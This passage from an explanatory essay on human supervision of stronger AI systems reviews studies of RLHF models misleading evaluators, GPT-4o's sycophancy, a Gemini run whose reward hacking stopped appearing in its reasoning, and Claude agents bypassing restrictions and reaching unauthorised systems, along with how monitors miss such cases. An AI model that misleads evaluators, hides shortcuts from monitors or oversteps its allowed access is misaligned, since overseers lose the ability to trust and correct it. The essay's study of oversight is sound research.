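Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its teachers were too alike. In common positions, the games of players rated up to 1500 contained less variety than those of players rated up to 1000. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. They could measure variety only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game,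 so their explanation is still a hypothesis.

A vote cannot remove a mistake that most of the voters share, such as taking a pawn without seeing that doing so loses the game ten moves later. On questions beyond human understanding, the most common human answer could easily be such a mistake.

The experiment also provides little evidence about going beyond human ability, since many people are rated above 1500. Zhang and colleagues point out that removing errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions a human expert could not. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count removing errors as one of three ways a model can surpass its sources, along with selecting the right skill from experts who know different things and generalizing to new skills. Variety among the experts helped in their tests too, but those experts were simulated.

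Human mistakes are harder to remove than random ones. In *Who Said What* (2017), researchers replaced 80 percent of the labels on pictures of handwritten digits with random wrong ones, and a model trained on them still read about 92 percent of new digits correctly. The right label was still the most common one for each digit because the wrong labels were spread over nine alternatives. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that this robustness does not extend to human errors, which are systematic enough for a model to learn.

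### Training on questions people can answer

People make fewer mistakes if they label only easy questions, an approach that Burns and colleagues tried with chess puzzles. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested it with science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They mostly used human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, an expert's rating or the number of reasoning steps.

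Their score compares three results on the same hard questions:

supervision gap recovered = (score after easy training − score without training) ÷ (score after hard training − score without training)

Suppose a model answers 50 percent of college questions correctly without training, 58 percent after training on high-school questions and 60 percent after training on college questions. Training on the easier questions then raises the score by 8 points, which is 80 percent of the 10-point gain from training on college questions. Unlike PGR, this measure does not credit the teacher with what the model could already do.

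The result was usually between 70 and 100 percent, and it held for several training methods, including one that only placed eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has, regardless of how hard the questions are. Easy examples could even work better than hard ones, because people label hard questions less accurately. On some specialised physics problems, people who have doctorates or are studying for them are wrong up to 40 percent of the time.

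In a later study, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found less encouraging results. They used the answers of thousands of models and a statistical method from educational testing to measure how hard questions are for AI models. They sorted each of six sets of questions into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. When the levels were far apart, it sometimes made a model perform worse than it had without training.

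The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because the questions that are hard for people often differ from those that are hard for models. Kordi and colleagues found little or no correlation between most human measures of difficulty and their own. A set of questions that are easy for people may therefore include many that are hard for models, and this variety could help explain the good results in the earlier study. But Hase and colleagues saw signs that performance may fall when the gap in human difficulty is large enough.

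The training method seems to matter too. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on simple versions of a task improved on complex versions with every method except plain fine-tuning. *Data Optimization for LLMs*, a survey from October 2026, says models trained mostly on easy examples struggle with harder ones, and that adding some difficult examples at key stages can help substantially. People supervising a superintelligent AI would have trouble following that advice because they could not label the difficult examples.

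Training on easy examples sometimes transfers to very different tasks. Canavan and colleagues trained a linear probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to identify computer commands that would install malicious software. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.87 on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 0.67 on one with 8 billion. This gives some support to the idea that a more capable student needs less from its teacher, but it compares only two models on one task.

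In all of these tests, people already knew the answers to the hard questions, so pretraining leakage could have made the results too optimistic.

### A model's own labels against human labels

If a model already has the knowledge, it may not need a teacher's labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label their own training examples. Their method works roughly as follows:

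1. It gives a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model considers most likely in view of all the others.
3. It resolves contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both having the label "true".
4. It keeps the change if the labels now fit together better, and otherwise usually rejects it.
5. It repeats the last three steps many times, which can also correct earlier labels.

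The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the finished labels and compared it with a copy trained on labels from outside.

| Task | Outside labels | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a mathematics problem right? | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
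| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | One person's opinion of each pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The model's own labels worked nearly as well as correct answers, and better than human opinions about which reply was more helpful and harmless. However, the "correct" answer was the majority view of four people. The model had become better at predicting what a group would say, which doesn't show that it could judge helpfulness better than people can.

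On the blog task, five annotators identified the male author in only 60 percent of pairs, compared with 80 percent for the model and 50 percent for guessing. They also labelled 48 pairs as examples for the model, and 53.8 percent of those labels were correct. When Wen and colleagues put these labels in the model's prompt, the model failed to use much of its ability. This is a direct case of people failing to elicit an ability greater than their own, although 48 labels barely more accurate than chance are a very weak form of teaching.

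The researchers also tested the method on a more realistic task by training two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one using a reward model built from human labels and the other using a reward model built from the pretrained model's own labels. The two did about equally well on average, but the assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Because another reward model scored the assistants, the comparison doesn't show directly which one people should prefer.

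The method fails when the model has no way to guess what the teacher wants. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked a model to judge which of two poems was better. The model's labels matched that person's preference no more often than chance. However much a model knows about poetry, it can't know about this preference unless the person reveals it.

The teacher still has to choose the question, since a model cannot label replies as "more helpful" until someone asks it about helpfulness. Wen and colleagues also expect people to write the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended. This work concerns the model's aims more than its skills. It may suit human supervisors, who know more about what they want than about superhuman mathematics, but checking an interpretation can also be hard.

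People also contribute before the method begins, by writing the text the model learned from in pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why mutually consistent labels can work as well as supplied ones, and the explanation relies on the pretrained model being a good starting point. The paper calls the full training process semi-supervised, even though the method itself uses no supplied labels.

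Without correct answers to check against, people may not notice when a model's labels are consistent but wrong. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. Existing methods that use no labels, and probes trained on easy questions, assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the mathematics. The researchers warn that if developers used such methods to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss, a flaw might stay hidden until it caused a catastrophe.

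### Copying a teacher's mistakes and exploiting them

A student who copies a teacher's mistake gives the wrong answer the teacher would have given, whereas one who exploits a teacher finds wrong answers the teacher will accept, including some the teacher would never have thought of. For example, a student who notices that a professor never checks references can start inventing them, although the professor has never invented one.

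Most small-model experiments test copying, because the student trains on a fixed set of labels. In RLHF, a model earns rewards for its own answers, so even without intending to deceive, it can discover weaknesses that don't appear in any label.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback affected human evaluators. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it, during which they could write their own tests and run the code.

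The researchers counted false approvals, meaning wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct. To make the comparison fair, they used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Arguments like those people had judged correct | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Replies like those chatbot users prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
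| Programming | Passing two very simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the accuracy of the models' answers, but it raised evaluators' approval rate by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task for answers from before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so the increase was not due to carelessness.

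After training, the reading models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

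Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much the experiment shows. They examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reading model had trained on drastically shortened passages. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of these no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see any of the passage. The reading model therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could reward little except persuasive arguments.

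Chandna and colleagues repeated the second version of the reading task with a newer Llama model, full passages for both models, and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared. When they reintroduced the missing-information problem but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but that pattern did not return. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

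According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the limits were deliberate, because human evaluators also work with limited information. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in released products trained on users' reactions. They object that the experiment does not show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The rise in false approvals still measures how those models affected those evaluators, but it is a poor estimate of the effect in well-built systems.

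Neither version quite matches people supervising a superintelligent AI. In the original experiment, the student and the reward model usually both lacked the information they needed, and in the corrected one both had it. A superintelligent AI would be like a student who has read the whole passage and is judged by someone who has not. Researchers could test that combination with the same materials. If the student became more accurate, that would suggest true answers are easier to defend even when the judge cannot check them. If it only became more persuasive, the teaching analogy would have a problem that averaging over judges could not solve, because they would all lack the same information.

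### Schoolchildren as supervisors

Burns and colleagues suggest in a footnote to their 2023 paper that third-graders could label examples for strong models. No published study appears to have tried this.

The nearest established method is "sandwiching", which Cotra proposed in 2021. It places a model between two groups of people, non-experts who supervise it and experts who know enough to judge the result. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, the non-expert wants a piece of software but cannot fully describe or check it, and the model writes the product plan. The expert only evaluates the plan.

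In an early test of sandwiching, Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people answer questions with an AI model's help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the teams did better than either the people or the model alone, though other studies have found that the benefits of such teamwork depend heavily on the task. The result shows that a person and a model can combine what they know, but not what a model would learn from training on that person's labels.

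The blog experiment is closer in that respect, because people labelled examples for a model that was better at the task. The schoolchildren could provide a larger test of the same kind by answering thousands of science questions whose correct answers adults already know. The researchers could then compare the children's labels with those of a small AI model. The children's answers would include shared misconceptions as well as slips. For example, many children think heavy objects always fall faster than light ones, so the researchers could see whether the strong model adopted that belief or corrected it.

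Even a good result with eight-year-olds would leave some doubt about adult supervisors. AI models have learned from far more writing by adults than by eight-year-olds, so imitation saliency may be a bigger problem with adults. Researchers could test this by also training a model on answers from adults who know little about a specialised subject, and having experts mark its work.

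## Records of people supervising AI systems now in use

AI systems already outperform most people at some tasks, and professional mathematicians on some open problems, so people are already supervising systems that are better than they are at the work. How well they can supervise depends on whether they can judge the work and whether the system cooperates, as the teaching analogy assumes the student does.

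### Mathematics with a proof checker

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A mathematician can easily spend weeks checking one hard paper.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The three withdrawals don't establish an error rate for the whole set, because nobody could have read all the others in a day.

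About 45 percent of the papers came with some code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The three withdrawn papers did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language. Checking a proof in Lean takes three steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem as a precise statement in Lean.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof in the same language.
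3. Lean checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained in *Lean* (2026) that the final check of a proof depends on a small core program called the kernel, and that other programs can check the same proof independently. The kernel needs no mathematical insight, just as someone who knows only the rules of chess can confirm that every move in a grandmaster's game is legal.

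Before AI wrote proofs of this kind, people already used Lean to check work they did not fully understand. The mathematician Peter Scholze spent much of 2019 obsessed with one of his own proofs and still had "some small lingering doubts". In 2020 he challenged others to formalize it. According to de Moura, a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections, and simplified it, without fully understanding it.

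A person still has to read the statement. A Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that it doesn't show that the statement means what its reader thinks it means. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. This looks right at first glance, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept it as a statement and reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous, because a proof of the wrong statement could then pass.

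For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result. When Xena published these figures in November, nobody had yet run all the necessary tests on many of the papers, though the post gave no reason to expect failures.

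Just reading a theorem's statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom Math used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines of code, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since an error in a definition could easily have made it false.

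Supervisors who use a proof checker hardly need the AI system to cooperate. To pass off a false theorem, a model would have to exploit a bug in Lean or get a misleading statement past its readers. Lean has had at least one such bug, and some people worry that AI systems will look for others because their training rewards accepted proofs. Both routes are possible, but they offer much less opportunity for deception than a long argument that only a few specialists can follow.

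Most work has no such checker because nobody can write down exactly what would count as success. A company could prove that its payroll software never pays anyone a negative salary, but that would not show that the software does what the company wanted. Success is even harder to specify for advice, policy and most scientific judgments. Even in mathematics, a checker such as Lean does not cover everything people care about, including academic conduct. In August 2026, experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over an earlier set of results (Scientific American, *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians.

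Mathematics offers good evidence that people can verify work they could not have produced, but little evidence for the teaching analogy. People rely on the proof checker for most of the judging, much as a teacher who never learned the subject relies on an answer key. A similar checker would help supervisors of a superintelligent AI wherever they could write one, but they would need another method for everything else.

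### An assistant that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later account, which Futurism quotes in *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It said this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that adding it weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

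Suppose, for example, that an honest reply scores 7 on the main signal and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 5 and 8. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest reply. If the two signals count equally, the honest reply averages 5.5 and the flattering one 6.5, so training favours flattery.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's testers said the model seemed slightly "off", even though the company had asked them to focus on tone and style and had not told them to look for flattery. OpenAI's automated tests did not catch the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, users who tried the new version in comparison tests rated it well, and that persuaded the company to release it.

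The supervisors here were able to spot the problem. People can recognise flattery, and they complained quickly once the update was public. But a user who rates one reply is reporting whether it was pleasing, which is a poor guide to whether months of such replies would be good for anyone. If most people enjoy praise, collecting more ratings does not help, because the new ratings will be biased in the same direction.

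The model became better at earning the rewards it was given, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it was resisting its training. Like the models in the experiments on misled evaluators, it exploited its supervisors' mistakes rather than copying them. Flattery is easy to spot, but an answer that pleased people because of an error they couldn't detect would not have brought the same complaints.

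### A model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts

When people cannot judge an AI system's finished work, they may be able to read how the system arrived at it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can let a weaker supervisor monitor a stronger system. In *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 OpenAI study, the older GPT-4o effectively monitored the more capable o3-mini by reading its reasoning. Such monitoring depends on the system continuing to write down what it is doing.

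Google has described a case where this began to fail. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts were reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. For instance, a programming model might write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

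The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of its solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that its reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A supervisor who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

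A teacher could cause the same thing by taking off marks whenever a pupil wrote "I guessed this step". Pupils would soon stop writing it, whether or not they stopped guessing. This could happen without any pupil planning to deceive anyone, and Google's figures do not show that the model planned to.

The evidence is limited to a small run that was not part of any model Google released but, unusually for a company's record, it includes a comparison. In a similar run where the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. Dragan and Popa gave the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

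Google's researchers could tell that unmentioned hacks were increasing because the solutions contained signs of hacking. When work is too difficult for people to judge, supervisors might have only the system's reasoning to go on. Correcting that reasoning to improve the system's behaviour could then remove their best evidence without their noticing.

### Agents that worked around restrictions

A system can also do what its supervisors asked by means they would have forbidden. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

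- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects and that it had notified every agency involved.

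The tasks were ordinary, such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as instructed. This explanation appears in a summary on a Korean developers' forum, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic also thought that clearer instructions about which systems and actions were allowed might have prevented some of the cases. But it acknowledged that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on training and automatic filters. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

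According to Anthropic, Claude was trying to do the task it was given but did not keep to the limits around it, like a research assistant who climbs through an archive's window to fetch a document. Good teachers often encourage persistence, and a student who keeps trying different approaches to a proof may well surpass them. Most students also understand, without being told, that some approaches are off limits. It is hard to tell from descriptions of Claude's actions whether it lacked that understanding or had it and gave it too little weight.

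Anyone can see that a model should not have submitted a sensitive form, so supervisors needed no special ability to judge these cases, but finding them is harder. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

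Anthropic had found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. The scan missed some transcripts that it should have included. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident there that dated from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed:

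1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access in about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.
3. The search found the four known incidents again and no others that were as serious.

One person reading a transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read 9.2 million. Anthropic therefore had little choice but to use AI, and it used Claude, the same family of models it was investigating. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so a reviewer may overlook what a closely related model got wrong. The search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked, but weaker evidence that it could find kinds of incidents nobody had yet noticed.

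### What companies report and what they can notice

Companies decide which results and failures to publish. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems in August 2026, it said each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without success. Without that number, readers could not tell whether OpenAI had solved ten problems out of ten or ten out of a thousand. For its October release, OpenAI did publish statistics on how many problems the model had attempted.

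Reports of misbehaviour have the same gap. Listing four kinds of unintended action doesn't show whether they came from a handful of tasks or a great many, and the rate matters more than the list. Anthropic also withheld the names of the organisations and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems. That is sensible, but it makes the company's explanations harder for outsiders to check.

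A count would still not show whether the supervisors' lack of ability was to blame. That would take a comparison, for example between experts and people who could not do the work themselves, with both groups supervising the same agent on the same tasks. Google's comparison isolated the effect of a penalty but did not vary the supervisor. Without such a test, the GPT-4o episode could be explained by people being poor judges of AI or by OpenAI giving too much weight to one kind of rating, which would be much easier to fix.

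The systems in these records are also far from superintelligent. They are better than most people at some tasks but still make mistakes that people can recognise, such as a flipped sign or a form that should never have been sent. The records include these failures only because a person or program noticed them. If a more capable system made mistakes that its supervisors could not recognise, the company's records might look better than they do now.
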